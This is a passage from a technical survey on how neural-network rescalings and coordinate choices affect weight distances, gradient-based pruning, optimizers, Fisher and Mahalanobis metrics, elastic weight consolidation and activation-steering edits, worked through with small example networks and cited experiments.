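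*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) derives generalization bounds from flatness in the quotient. The bounds apply to networks that fit their training data exactly under a squared loss, and they require the data to cover the area around each training point well enough. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly. Removing the dependence on coordinates makes the hypothesis testable, but flatness may still be a poor predictor on some tasks.

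### Ranking parts of a network by their gradients

Gradients depend on coordinates for the same reason. At (1, 2), the gradient of the example's loss is 2 for a and 1 for b, so a appears to matter more. At (10, 0.2), which computes the same function, the gradients are 0.2 and 10, and b appears to matter 50 times as much.

Kim's pruning study tested how often such reversals affect real decisions. Kim ranked the attention heads in each layer of trained text classifiers, before and after a rescaling that changed no prediction, and compared the top three. Across 66 audits, the median overlap was 1/3, so the typical rescaling replaced two of the three heads that seemed most important. In some audits, all three were replaced.

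Kim obtained the pruned accuracies of 50.92% for the original sentiment classifier and 94.84% for its rescaled version in a harsher test, which ranked all the heads in a model together and removed the lowest 15%. Milder rescalings also had effects. In one model, the average top-three overlap was 0.787 with mild factors and 0.512 with aggressive ones. After pruning, a mild rescaling led to an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but gaps of less than one point on the sentiment task.

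Kim also proved that rescaling can produce any ranking at all. Suppose that a head's two paired matrices have squared gradient norms u and v. Dividing one matrix by c and multiplying the other by c changes the head's squared score to

uc² + v/c²

If u and v are both positive, this expression takes every value from its minimum, 2√(uv), upward. One can therefore choose any scores above all the heads' minimums, assign them to the heads in any order, and find a factor c for each head that produces its score. The theorem requires each head, or each group of heads that shares a key, to have its own factor. Kim used this method to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in one layer of a trained model, with factors between 0.159 and 4.53. The output scores changed by less than 0.00001.

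Some alternatives gave the same top three heads in every audit. One removed each head and measured how much the output changed. Another *balanced* each pair of matrices before computing gradients, by rescaling them until their norms were equal. Balancing made both versions of a model lose the same heads, but Kim notes that removing those heads can still harm accuracy.

### Optimizers and the choice of coordinates

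If gradients depend on coordinates, so does training. Suppose the two-weight network is now trained to return 0 for the input 1, so the loss is (ab)²/2. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, here 0.01. One step from (1, 1) takes the product ab from 1 to about 0.98. At (10, 0.1), the product is also 1, but the gradient for b is 10, so one step takes both b and the product to exactly zero.

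Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Its first step therefore moves both weights by 0.01 from either starting point. The products become 0.98 and 0.90, which still differ, but by less than with gradient descent.

An optimizer is equivariant if networks that start on the same orbit still share an orbit after every step. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proved that no standard optimizer has this property when both networks use the same learning rate. Multiplying a matrix by c makes its gradient c times smaller, but the optimizer would have to take a step c times larger to keep the two networks equivalent. Gradient descent takes a smaller step, and Adam takes a step of about the same size.

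The theorem covers gradient descent, momentum, Adam, AdamW, Lion and several other optimizers that update each matrix from its own gradient history. Other rules could be equivariant, such as one whose steps are inversely proportional to the gradient or one that updates the two matrices of a pair jointly. AdamW also becomes equivariant if one adjusts its learning rate, weight decay and stabilizing constant separately for each rescaled weight, but this requires knowing the rescaling factors.

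To measure the practical effect, Kim trained a language model with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps, then rescaled paired matrices in a copy. This changed the initial validation loss by less than 0.0001. Kim then trained both versions for another 5,000 steps with a fresh optimizer. The unedited version reached an average perplexity of 20.84, and the rescaled version reached 24.62. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The gap appeared in all seven repetitions. Rebalancing the matrices at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards brought the rescaled version's perplexity to within 0.02 of the unedited version's.

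### Weights as a record of training

This result supports one argument that weight distance is meaningful. If optimizers treat equivalent networks differently, then training singles out particular coordinates, and distances in those coordinates may carry information about how training went.

The two-weight network supports part of this argument. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga. Then a² and b² both change at the rate −2gab, so a² − b² stays constant. If the target is 1, a network that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts near (10, 0) ends near (10, 0.1). We can therefore infer from the final position on the orbit how unbalanced the weights were at the start.

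But the distance traveled is a poor measure of how much the function changed. The first network moves 0.71 while its product rises from 0.25 to 1. The second moves only 0.1 while its product rises from about 0 to 1, so its function changes more over about one-seventh of the distance.

Training leaves similar traces in real models. In Pythia 410M, a public language model, Kim found that the norms of paired query and key matrices differed by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers. The models in Kim's pruning study were much closer to balance. In another experiment, a 101-million-parameter model ended ordinary training with only a slight imbalance, and removing the imbalance barely affected perplexity. Position on the orbit can therefore differ considerably between normally trained models, for reasons that have little to do with what the models compute.

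The record is also easy to erase. Balancing a model's matrices, or using a compression tool that rescales them, changes the weights but not the function, so the distance to an earlier checkpoint then includes the rescaling as well as the training.

The case for using weight distance is strongest when an engineer compares several fine-tuned versions of the same checkpoint, made with the same optimizer and never rescaled. Their distances from the checkpoint are then measured in the same coordinates and from a known starting point. Even then, experiments are needed to show how well weight change predicts a practical outcome such as forgetting. The raw distance between independently trained models mixes differences in function with differences in scaling, rotation and the order of the units.

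### Distances between orbits and between products

One way to remove this mixture is to measure the distance between orbits, using the closest pair of settings that compute the two functions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* describes a practical version, which aligns two independently trained transformers by rotating the residual stream, reordering the hidden units in each layer and matching the attention heads. One of the paper's methods chooses these changes to make the weights as close as possible. Finding the best combination is hard in a large model, so a distance computed this way may be larger than the true minimum.

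This minimum is meaningful for rotations and reorderings because they preserve Euclidean length, but rescaling does not preserve it. In the two-weight network, the settings (t, 1/t) and (t, 2/t) have products 1 and 2 and lie 1/t apart. This gap approaches zero as t grows, so the distance between the two orbits is zero even though one function is twice the other.

Balancing avoids this collapse. Kim proved that if neither matrix is zero, each orbit of positive rescalings has exactly one point where the paired matrices have equal norms, so we can measure the distance between these balanced points. For pairs of weights with products 1 and 2, the balanced points are (1, 1) and (√2, √2), which are 0.59 apart. If the allowed changes also include rotations, we still have to match those.

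Comparing the products of weights is often simpler than comparing the weights themselves. The product is ab for the two-weight network and the update BA for a low-rank adapter.

| Settings compared | Euclidean distance | Smallest gap between orbits | Distance between balanced points | Difference between products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) | 9.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0.1) and (10, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |

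The last two columns are both invariant and both separate the two functions, but they can rank changes differently. Raising the product from 1 to 2 changes it by 1 and moves the balanced point by 0.59. Raising it from 100 to 102 changes it by 2 but moves the balanced point by 0.14. Since the output is abx, the difference between products matches the absolute change in the output. The balanced distance gives less weight to a change when the product is already large.

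For low-rank adapters, comparing products loses no information about the function. Kim proves that two pairs of full-rank factors with the same product always lie on the same orbit, so the distance between products is zero only when the adapters make the same update. The comparison also takes little compute, because the squared norm of BA equals the trace of (B'B)(AA'), which involves only r × r matrices for an adapter of rank r. A similar formula gives the distance between two adapters.

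In attention, the corresponding products are W_Q'W_K for the scores and W_O W_V for the output. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) combines models by merging these products and then splitting the results back into separate matrices, which avoids searching for matching coordinates inside each head.

Comparing products of weight matrices isn't always enough. If two transformers are identical except that one has a rotated residual stream, their products differ until someone undoes the rotation. With rotary position embedding, the rotation R(τ) also affects the attention scores, so a full comparison has to include W_Q'R(τ)W_K at each relevant distance τ between tokens.

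The product of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights does not fully determine what the unit computes. A unit with both weights equal to 1 computes ReLU(x), while a unit with both weights equal to −1 computes −ReLU(−x). The product is 1 in both cases, but for the input 1 the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

A distance between products also treats all inputs to a matrix alike. Suppose two updates differ only in how they transform one direction, and no activation the model produces has a component in that direction. The distance between the updates can be large even though they have identical effects on every input the model receives.

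## Which metrics give the same answer in every coordinate system?

An edit keeps its length after a rewriting if the metric changes along with the coordinates. Suppose the rewriting turns every activation h into Dh, where D is an invertible matrix. The edit d becomes Dd, and the metric M has to become (D')⁻¹MD⁻¹. The squared length in the new coordinates is then

(Dd)'(D')⁻¹MD⁻¹(Dd) = d'D'(D')⁻¹MD⁻¹Dd = d'Md

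because D'(D')⁻¹ and D⁻¹D both equal the identity. The same rule covers weight edits, with D acting on the weights.

Kristiadi and colleagues point out that this works for any metric, even the identity. But a user without a record of past rewritings needs a procedure that computes M from the current network and gives (D')⁻¹MD⁻¹ for the rewritten one.

When a change of coordinates turns each activation h into Dh, a suitable matrix M must become (D')⁻¹MD⁻¹. Both activations and gradients can supply such a matrix. For activations, hh' becomes Dhh'D', so the inverse of an average of these matrices follows the rule. A readout r becomes (D')⁻¹r, because r'h has to stay the same, and gradients with respect to the activation change in the same way. The matrix rr' therefore becomes (D')⁻¹rr'D⁻¹, which follows the rule without an inverse. A metric made from activations compares an edit with the variation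 in a dataset, while one made from output gradients measures the edit's effect on the output.

### Comparing an edit with the data

The *covariance matrix* Σ of a layer's activations is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)' over a dataset, where μ is the mean activation. *Mahalanobis distance* uses Σ⁻¹ as its metric. When h becomes Dh, Σ becomes DΣD' and Σ⁻¹ becomes (D')⁻¹Σ⁻¹D⁻¹. The factors of D cancel when the distance is computed, so Mahalanobis distance is invariant under every invertible linear map.

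With a single coordinate, the Mahalanobis length of an edit is its size divided by the standard deviation. In the two-unit network, suppose the first input is 0 or 2 and the second is 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally common. The hidden values then have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and no correlation. Edit A adds 0.3 to the first unit, so its length is 0.3. Edit B adds 0.5 to the second, so its length is 0.25. Rescaling the units by 10 and 0.1 changes the standard deviations to 10 and 0.2 and the edits to 3 and 0.05. The lengths are still 0.3 and 0.25.

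*Whitening* gives the same lengths by changing the coordinates instead of the metric. It multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the covariance the identity, so the Euclidean length of a whitened activation equals the Mahalanobis length of the original. Cain describes whitening as a canonical choice of coordinates, though it is unique only up to a rotation, which doesn't affect Euclidean length. Cain's version of Σ averages hh' without subtracting the mean. The proof above still works, but adding a constant vector to every activation and cancelling it in the next layer then changes the lengths, which subtracting the mean would prevent.

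The lengths now depend on the dataset. If the second input is 0 or 1 instead of 0 or 4, its standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the length of B rises from 0.25 to 1, making B the longer edit even though the network is the same. However, they do not depend on the later layers. If the second readout weight were 100 instead of 1, B would change the output by 50 instead of 0.5, but its Mahalanobis length would stay the same.

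If the second input is always 4, the second unit has zero variance and Σ has no inverse. As the variance approaches zero, the length of B grows without bound, so a limit on edit size would forbid any movement in a direction where the data never vary. The *pseudoinverse*, a standard substitute for a missing inverse, gives B a length of zero, so the same limit would allow any amount of movement in that direction.

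The pseudoinverse also depends on coordinates. Suppose the activations vary only along (1, 0), with variance 1, so that the edit (0, 1) has length zero. A change of coordinates that keeps (1, 0) and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1) leaves the variation along (1, 0), but the edit becomes (1, 1), with length 1. However, edits that stay within the directions in which the data vary have the same length in every coordinate system. Small samples can leave many directions without measured variance. For example, 1,000 activations from a layer with 4,096 dimensions leave at least 3,097 such directions.

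### Measuring an edit by its effect on the output

We can measure the size of an edit by how much it changes a network's output probabilities, without referring to any internal coordinates. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a network with one numerical output, we can treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, which corresponds to training with squared error.

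Let θ be the numbers someone may edit, either the weights or an activation, and let p(y) be the probability of output y. The *score* s(y) is the gradient of ln p(y) with respect to θ. The *Fisher information matrix* is the average of its product with itself,

F = E[s(y)s(y)']

where y follows the model's own probabilities. For weights, Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, also averages over inputs from a chosen distribution. The score is a gradient, so F follows the transformation rule.

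F also gives the KL divergence caused by a small edit d. To second order,

ln p_new(y) ≈ ln p(y) + d's(y) + ½d'S(y)d

where S(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p(y). The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is the average of ln p(y) − ln p_new(y) over outputs from the old distribution. The average of s(y) is the sum of p(y)s(y), which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so this average is zero. Differentiating the same sum once more shows that E[s(y)s(y)' + S(y)] is also zero, so the average of S(y) is −F. This leaves

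KL ≈ ½d'Fd

with an error of third order in d. Martens notes that the KL divergence in the opposite direction has the same second-order term. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) states the result as a distance: the Fisher length of a small step is the square root of twice the KL divergence. A Fisher length of 0.1 therefore means a divergence of about 0.005.

When the edit changes the probabilities directly, the squared Fisher length is the sum of u²/p over the outcomes, where u is the change in an outcome's probability p. With two outcomes, moving one probability from 50 to 51 per cent has a length of 0.02, while moving it from 1 to 2 per cent has a length of 0.10. The second length is greater because a one-point change is easier to detect in a sample when the outcome is rare.

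### Chentsov's theorem

Mahalanobis distance and the Fisher metric are both invariant under changes of coordinates, so this invariance can't single out the Fisher metric. Chentsov's theorem singles it out by adding a requirement about the outcomes rather than the coordinates.

A *Riemannian metric* assigns a matrix M to every point of a space, and here the points are probability distributions. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the outcome that keeps all the information about which distribution in a given family produced it. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias and, if it lands heads, toss a second coin known to be fair. If the first coin is also fair, adding the second toss changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) for heads and tails to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for heads-heads, heads-tails and tails. The second toss provides no information about the first coin's bias, so the result of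 the first toss is a sufficient statistic.

A small change (u, −u) in the original probabilities becomes (u/2, u/2, −u) in the longer list. Its squared Euclidean length falls from 2u² to 1.5u². Its squared Fisher length is u²/0.5 + u²/0.5 = 4u² before, and

(u²/4)/0.25 + (u²/4)/0.25 + u²/0.5 = 4u²

after. Chentsov proved that, on finite sets of outcomes, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric that all sufficient statistics leave unchanged, up to a constant factor.

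Picozzi sketches the proof. When all outcomes are equally likely, relabelling them must not change any length, so every outcome must count equally. Splitting outcomes into equal parts then extends the result to any rational probabilities. For example, (1/3, 2/3) becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) when the second outcome is split in two. Continuity extends the result to the remaining distributions.

The theorem requires a metric for each finite number of outcomes, and the invariance must hold across all of them. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) considers infinite sets of outcomes. The precise statement and proof are delicate in that case, according to *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023). *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) describes an extension that requires invariance even under discontinuous statistics, and argues that this requirement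 is too strong for exponential families, such as the normal distributions. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the original theorem covers its next-token probabilities.

Discarding information about the outcome can shorten a Fisher length but never increase it. For example, if we record only whether the next token is a verb, an edit that replaces one verb with another has length zero. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates the theorem in terms of a property like this.

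Some accounts do not clearly distinguish the two kinds of invariance. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) describes the Fisher matrix as in some sense the only matrix whose metric is invariant to reparametrization. Picozzi separates the two properties. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that invariance to reparametrization should not determine the choice of metric, because other metrics are also invariant.

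The theorem also treats outcomes as labels without meaning. Moving 1 per cent of probability from "happy" to "glad" has the same Fisher length as moving it from "happy" to "furious", if "glad" and "furious" start with equal probabilities. Distinguishing these changes requires a separate metric on the tokens.

### The pullback metric on an activation

Chentsov's theorem concerns probabilities, but an edit usually changes an activation many layers before the model computes them. Let h be that activation and λ the final vector that the output matrix W multiplies. The *Jacobian* J contains the derivatives of λ with respect to h, so adding a small edit d to h changes λ by about Jd. W has one row w_t for each token t, and a softmax turns Wλ into probabilities.

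The gradient of ln p_t with respect to λ is w_t − w̄, where w̄ is the average row of W weighted by the probabilities. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, averages the product of this gradient with itself and obtains

H = W'(diag(p) − pp')W

This is the covariance of the rows of W under the model's current prediction. The change Jd in λ therefore causes a KL divergence of about ½(Jd)'H(Jd), which equals ½d'(J'HJ)d. The matrix

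G = J'HJ

is the *pullback metric* on h. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive it for steering at intermediate layers. When h becomes Dh and the later weights absorb D⁻¹, J becomes JD⁻¹, so G becomes (D')⁻¹GD⁻¹ as the rule requires.

In the two-unit network, J is the readout (1, 1) and H is 1, so the pullback length of an edit is the absolute change in the output. This length is the same in both versions of the network.

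With a softmax, the length also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose there are only two tokens and an edit raises the difference between their scores by 0.1. The edit has a length of 0.05 when both tokens have probability 0.5, and 0.01 when one has probability 0.99.

### The two-weight network

The Fisher metric on weights has the same form as G, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights and an average over inputs. For f(x) = abx and the single input 1, the score is (y − ab)(b, a), and (y − ab)² has an average of 1. The Fisher matrix therefore has b² and a² on its diagonal and ab in the other two places, and a step (Δa, Δb) has length

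|bΔa + aΔb|

The rescaling from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies Δa by 10 and divides Δb by 10.

| Step at (1, 1) | Same step at (10, 0.1) | Euclidean lengths | Fisher length in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.1 and 1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.01) | 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (1, −0.01) | 0.14 and 1.00 | 0 |

At a setting with zero loss, this F equals the Hessian, whose trace differs between the two settings. The trace changes because it sums curvatures along steps of Euclidean length 1. The length of a given step under F doesn't depend on its Euclidean length, so it stays the same.

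### Natural gradient and elastic weight consolidation

For very small steps, ordinary gradient descent reduces the loss most per unit of Euclidean length, while *natural gradient descent*, which Amari developed in the 1990s, reduces it most per unit of Fisher length. The natural gradient step is −ηF⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate. In new coordinates, g becomes (D')⁻¹g and F⁻¹ becomes DF⁻¹D', so the step becomes −ηDF⁻¹g. This is the original step written in the new coordinates, so the method is equivariant under linear coordinate changes, unlike the standard optimizers that Kim studied.

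Ollivier (2013), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, tested whether such methods help in practice by training a small network to compress and reconstruct 16 random strings of 100 bits. Networks with sigmoid units and networks with tanh units can compute the same hidden functions with different weights. After 10,000 passes through the data, ordinary gradient descent had an error of about 36 bits per string with sigmoid units and 25 with tanh. In the same computing time, a version of natural gradient that treats each unit separately reduced the error to between 0.3 and 1.5 bits.

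*Elastic weight consolidation* uses the Fisher metric as a penalty on weight changes. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced it for training one network on several tasks in turn. After the first task, the method approximates the plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained weights θ*. The diagonal of F gives each weight's precision, the inverse of its variance. Training on the next task then adds the penalty

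(λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

where λ sets the overall strength. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffness F_i. A penalty with the same stiffness everywhere, the paper argues, would protect the first task only by preventing the network from learning the second.

In the two-weight network at (10, 0.1), F_i is 0.01 for a and 100 for b. A change of 1 in a therefore receives the same penalty as a change of 0.01 in b, and both change the output by 0.1.

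*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still uses the method, but describes it with a slightly different matrix, the *empirical Fisher*, which averages over the labels in the data instead of outputs from the model. The empirical Fisher also follows the transformation rule if its off-diagonal entries are kept, but Martens argues that it is considerably less useful as an approximation. The two-weight network shows one reason. If the label is 1 and ab = 1, the gradient is zero, so every entry of the empirical Fisher is zero and the penalty is zero for any change in the weights.

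### Keeping only the diagonal

The full penalty is (λ/2)(θ − θ*)'F(θ − θ*). *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that people often keep only the diagonal of F because the full matrix is so large. Rescaling each coordinate separately doesn't change the diagonal penalty. If coordinate i is multiplied by c, then the difference d_i = θ_i − θ*_i becomes cd_i and the diagonal entry F_i becomes F_i/c², so F_i d_i² stays the same.

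A rotation breaks this invariance. In the two-unit network, all four entries of the pullback metric are 1. Keeping only the diagonal gives the identity matrix, so the edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a diagonal length of 1.41. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees aligns the axes with these two edits. The full matrix becomes diagonal with entries 2 and 0, and the edits become (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). Their diagonal lengths are now 2 and 0, which are the correct Fisher lengths.

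Rotating the coordinates doesn't change Euclidean length, but stretching them does. By contrast, the elastic weight consolidation penalty stays the same when the hidden units of a ReLU network are rescaled, but generally changes when someone rotates the residual stream, as compression tools such as QuaRot do.

The diagonal length can be wrong even where it is invariant. In the two-weight network, the step (0.1, −0.1) at (1, 1) has a Fisher length of zero but a diagonal length of 0.14. The rescaled step (1, −0.01) also has a diagonal length of 0.14. The diagonal penalty therefore discourages movement along the orbit equally before and after rescaling, although such movement does not change the network's output.

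Ollivier measured how much the dropped entries matter. Switching from sigmoid to tanh units divides the connection weights by 4 and adds a quarter of their sum to the unit's constant, so it mixes coordinates as well as rescaling them. A *quasi-diagonal* method, which keeps the entries linking each weight to its unit's constant, had errors between 1.5 and 3.5 bits on the string task. Without those entries, the error was about 12 bits with sigmoid units and 3.5 with tanh. *Practical Riemannian Neural Networks* (2016) also found that quasi-diagonal methods widely outperformed diagonal ones. Both comparisons concern optimization on fairly small problems, so they don't show how much using only the diagonal weakens a penalty on forgetting.

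### Zero lengths, large steps and computing cost

The Fisher matrix on weights is singular (it has no inverse) whenever a network's coordinates can change continuously without changing its function. A small change of this kind leaves every output the same, so its Fisher length is zero. In the attention layer with eight value heads, for example, each of the 131,072 free parameters in the choice of value coordinates normally adds a direction of zero length. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix is therefore not a proper Riemannian metric on the weights of such networks.

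The pullback metric on an activation can also give nonzero edits a length of zero, as it does for the edit (1, −1) in the two-unit network. Mabrok shows that, at the final layer, the metric's rank is at most the smaller of the activation's dimension and one less than the number of tokens.

A Fisher length also depends on the inputs used to compute it. If the only input to the two-weight network is 0, every step has length zero, and if the only input is 2, every length in the table doubles. Likewise, a metric computed from English text may give a short length to an edit that changes how a model writes code. Chentsov's theorem doesn't determine which inputs to average over.

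The KL formula is accurate only for small edits. At (1, 1), the step (0.1, −0.1) has a Fisher length of zero but changes the product ab from 1 to 0.99. The step (1, 1) has a length of 2 but changes the product by 3, from 1 to 4. Picozzi compared the formula with the measured KL divergence for small activation edits at 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. For a known edit of any size, running the model with and without the edit gives the exact KL divergence, which is also invariant.

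Large steps cause a further problem when the change of coordinates is not linear. Suppose natural gradient raises a weight from 1 to 1.5. If we use the weight's logarithm as the coordinate instead, the matching step adds 0.5 to the logarithm, and the weight ends at about 1.65. The two steps nearly agree only when they are very small. Martens explains that natural gradient therefore loses exact invariance at practical step sizes, though it may remain approximately invariant.

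The full matrix is also too large to store for most models. A network with 100,000 weights has a Fisher matrix with 10 billion entries, and a model with 8 billion weights has one with about 6 × 10¹⁹. But we can compute the length of a single edit without the matrix. Martens describes how to multiply F by a vector with one linearized forward pass and one backward pass per input, and computing the length takes only the linearized forward pass.

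Finding the best edit is harder because it involves the inverse. Wang and colleagues estimate that for an 8-billion-parameter model, computing J alone for one activation would take thousands of Jacobian-vector products at every step. They approximate the solution without forming the matrix, using a few hundred partial forward passes per case.

### Damping brings coordinates back

*Damping* replaces a singular matrix G with G + αI, where α is a small positive number. The sum has an inverse, and every nonzero edit has a positive length. But the identity matrix I doesn't follow the transformation rule that G follows, so the damped length depends on coordinates.

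In the two-unit network, edit C is (1, −1). With α = 0.01, its squared length is 0.01 × 2, so its length is 0.14, the shortest of the three edits. In the rescaled network, C becomes (10, −0.1) and its length is 1.00, the longest of the three. The last column of the table replaces the identity with Σ⁻¹, using the dataset in which the hidden values have standard deviations of 1 and 2.

| Edit | No damping, both versions | αI, original | αI, rescaled | αΣ⁻¹, both versions |
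|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| B: (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C: (1, −1) | 0 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Choosing a smaller α does not solve the problem when we search for an edit, because any positive α breaks ties between edits that have the same length under G. Suppose we want the shortest edit that raises the output by 1. Without damping, every edit whose entries add up to 1 has the same length. With any positive α, the shortest edit in the original network is (0.5, 0.5). In the rescaled network it is about (0.001, 0.1), which corresponds to (0.0001, 0.9999) in the original coordinates, so almost the whole edit falls on the second unit.

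Picozzi tested this in Pythia-410M, a public language model. For each of 12 prompts, Picozzi computed the damped natural-gradient direction (G + αR)⁻¹q at the final activation before the output matrix, where q is the gradient of the quantity to be changed and R is the damping matrix, initially the identity. Picozzi then changed the coordinates, stretching some directions up to 100 times more than others, solved the problem again and mapped the answer back. When R followed the transformation rule, the result differed from the original direction by at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹³ of its length. When R was reset to the identity, the median difference was 1.23 times the original direction's length and the smallest was 0.54 times.

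A change in update direction doesn't always affect how well a method works. On a single small task with weak damping, Ollivier found that damping made sigmoid and tanh networks follow different training paths after about a dozen steps, but that they performed equally well overall. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) notes that strong damping overwhelms directions with small eigenvalues and moves natural gradient toward ordinary gradient descent. Its experiments add a multiple of F's diagonal to F, instead of a multiple of the identity, which preserves invariance when each coordinate is rescaled separately but not under rotation.

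Adding αI to G as damping causes less trouble in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where the weights can absorb only rotations and one common scale g. Rotations leave the identity unchanged. The common scale divides G by g², so the damped metric still follows the rule if α is also divided by g². This happens automatically when α is a fixed fraction of G's largest eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues also adapt their damping to G's eigenvalues. For ReLU hidden units, queries and keys, the weights can absorb stretching by different amounts in different directions, so adjusting α isn't enough.

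Transforming R along with the coordinates preserves the answer, but we still have to choose which version of the network starts with R as the identity. Picozzi therefore calls the transformed identity consistent but not canonical. As the last column of the table shows, setting R = Σ⁻¹ removes that choice, because Σ⁻¹ follows the transformation rule automatically.

The metric G + αΣ⁻¹ can be used even when some directions have zero variance and Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist, because its inverse can be written as Σ(GΣ + αI)⁻¹, which doesn't require inverting Σ. The resulting edit stays within the directions in which the data vary. It doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it does depend on the dataset used to compute Σ, the inputs used to compute G and the value of α.

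## Does the choice of metric change which activation edit is smallest?

An engineer steering a model usually wants to raise some readout q'h of an activation h by an amount r. Many edits do this, and the metric determines which is smallest. The smallest edit usually differs between metrics, and these edits can have very different side effects.

### The shortest edit that reaches a target

We want the smallest squared length d'Md among the edits with q'd = r. At the minimum, the gradient of the squared length, 2Md, has to be a multiple of q. Otherwise a small step that keeps q'd fixed would shorten the edit. So d is a multiple of M⁻¹q, and the target fixes the multiple:

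d = r M⁻¹q / (q'M⁻¹q)

Every other edit that reaches the target has the form d + k, where q'k = 0. Its squared length is d'Md + 2k'Md + k'Mk. The middle term is zero because Md is a multiple of q, so the squared length of d + k exceeds that of d by k'Mk.

If M is the identity, the formula gives rq/(q'q), which is a step along q. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual additive steering methods implicitly use this metric.

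In the two-unit network, q is the readout (1, 1). Suppose the network also has a second output, with readout (1, 0), which depends only on the first unit. We want to raise the original output by 1. The table lists every edit in the original coordinates, using the rescaling and dataset from the damping example in the previous section, where the first two edits already appeared.

| Metric | Shortest edit | Change in the second output |
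|---|---|---|
| Identity, original network | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Identity, rescaled network | (0.0001, 0.9999) | 0.0001 |
| Σ⁻¹, either network | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| Pullback metric of both outputs, either network | (0, 1) | 0 |

All four edits raise the first output by exactly 1. The side effect in the second row is small only because of the particular rescaling factors used. If the two factors were swapped, almost the whole edit would fall on the first unit and change the second output by nearly 1. The pullback metric avoids the side effect because it also measures changes in the second output.

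The formula also gives the price of choosing an edit with the wrong metric. Suppose the real cost of an edit is d'Gd, but we choose the edit with the identity. Its cost divided by the lowest possible cost is

(q'Gq)(q'G⁻¹q) / (q'q)²

This ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when q is an eigenvector of G. If G is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the ratio is 1 for q = (1, 0) but 25.5 for q = (1, 1). The ratio can therefore be large when the metric's eigenvalues are very unequal, but it also depends on how q is spread across the metric's eigenvectors.

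### Probes and displacements

A *probe* is a readout fitted to detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French. A *displacement* is a change to an activation. A computer stores both as lists of the same length, but a change of coordinates affects them differently, as the previous section showed. In the two-unit network, rescaling turns the displacement (1, 1) into (10, 0.1) and the probe (1, 1) into (0.1, 10). Adding the probe's numbers to the activation therefore produces a different edit in each version of the network. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls this addition a type mismatch.

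A rule that computes a displacement from a probe alone cannot be independent of coordinates unless the displacement is always zero. Yao and colleagues prove this in general, and two coordinate changes show it for the probe (1, 0). Suppose the rule gives the displacement (a, b). Doubling the second coordinate leaves the probe at (1, 0), so the rule must still give (a, b). But the original displacement is now written (a, 2b), so b must be zero. Adding the first coordinate to the second also leaves the probe at (1, 0), but the displacement is then written (a, a + b), so a must be zero too.

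A metric M converts a probe q into a direction, M⁻¹q, that can be added to an activation. If M follows the transformation rule of the previous section, M⁻¹q changes under a change of coordinates exactly as a displacement does. Adding q directly to the activation amounts to choosing M = I.

The choice of metric is less arbitrary in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. The weights can absorb only rotations and one common scale, so the direction of the edit does not depend on the coordinates, but its strength does. Tripling the stream divides every probe by 3, so adding the probe with the same coefficient gives an edit one-ninth as large relative to the activation as before.

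Many steering vectors are displacements, not probes. They are differences between the mean activations of two sets of prompts, and adding them requires no metric. Such a difference can still point in the direction of the shortest edit for some probe and metric. If Σ is the covariance within each set and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means, the classical linear discriminant probe is q = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). With the metric M = Σ⁻¹, the shortest edit has direction M⁻¹q = μ₁ − μ₀. Describing additive steering as Euclidean therefore fits methods that add a probe better than methods that add a difference of means. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that the fixed directions are empirical estimates, not probes carried back through the network.

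A single study can use the same vector as both a probe and a displacement. Yao and colleagues give the example of well-known work on why language models refuse requests, in which researchers added a difference of means to activations and also removed that direction by projection. A projection h − (s'h)s uses s first as a probe, to measure how much to remove, and then as a displacement, so it needs a metric even though adding s does not.

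### From the causal inner product to dual steering

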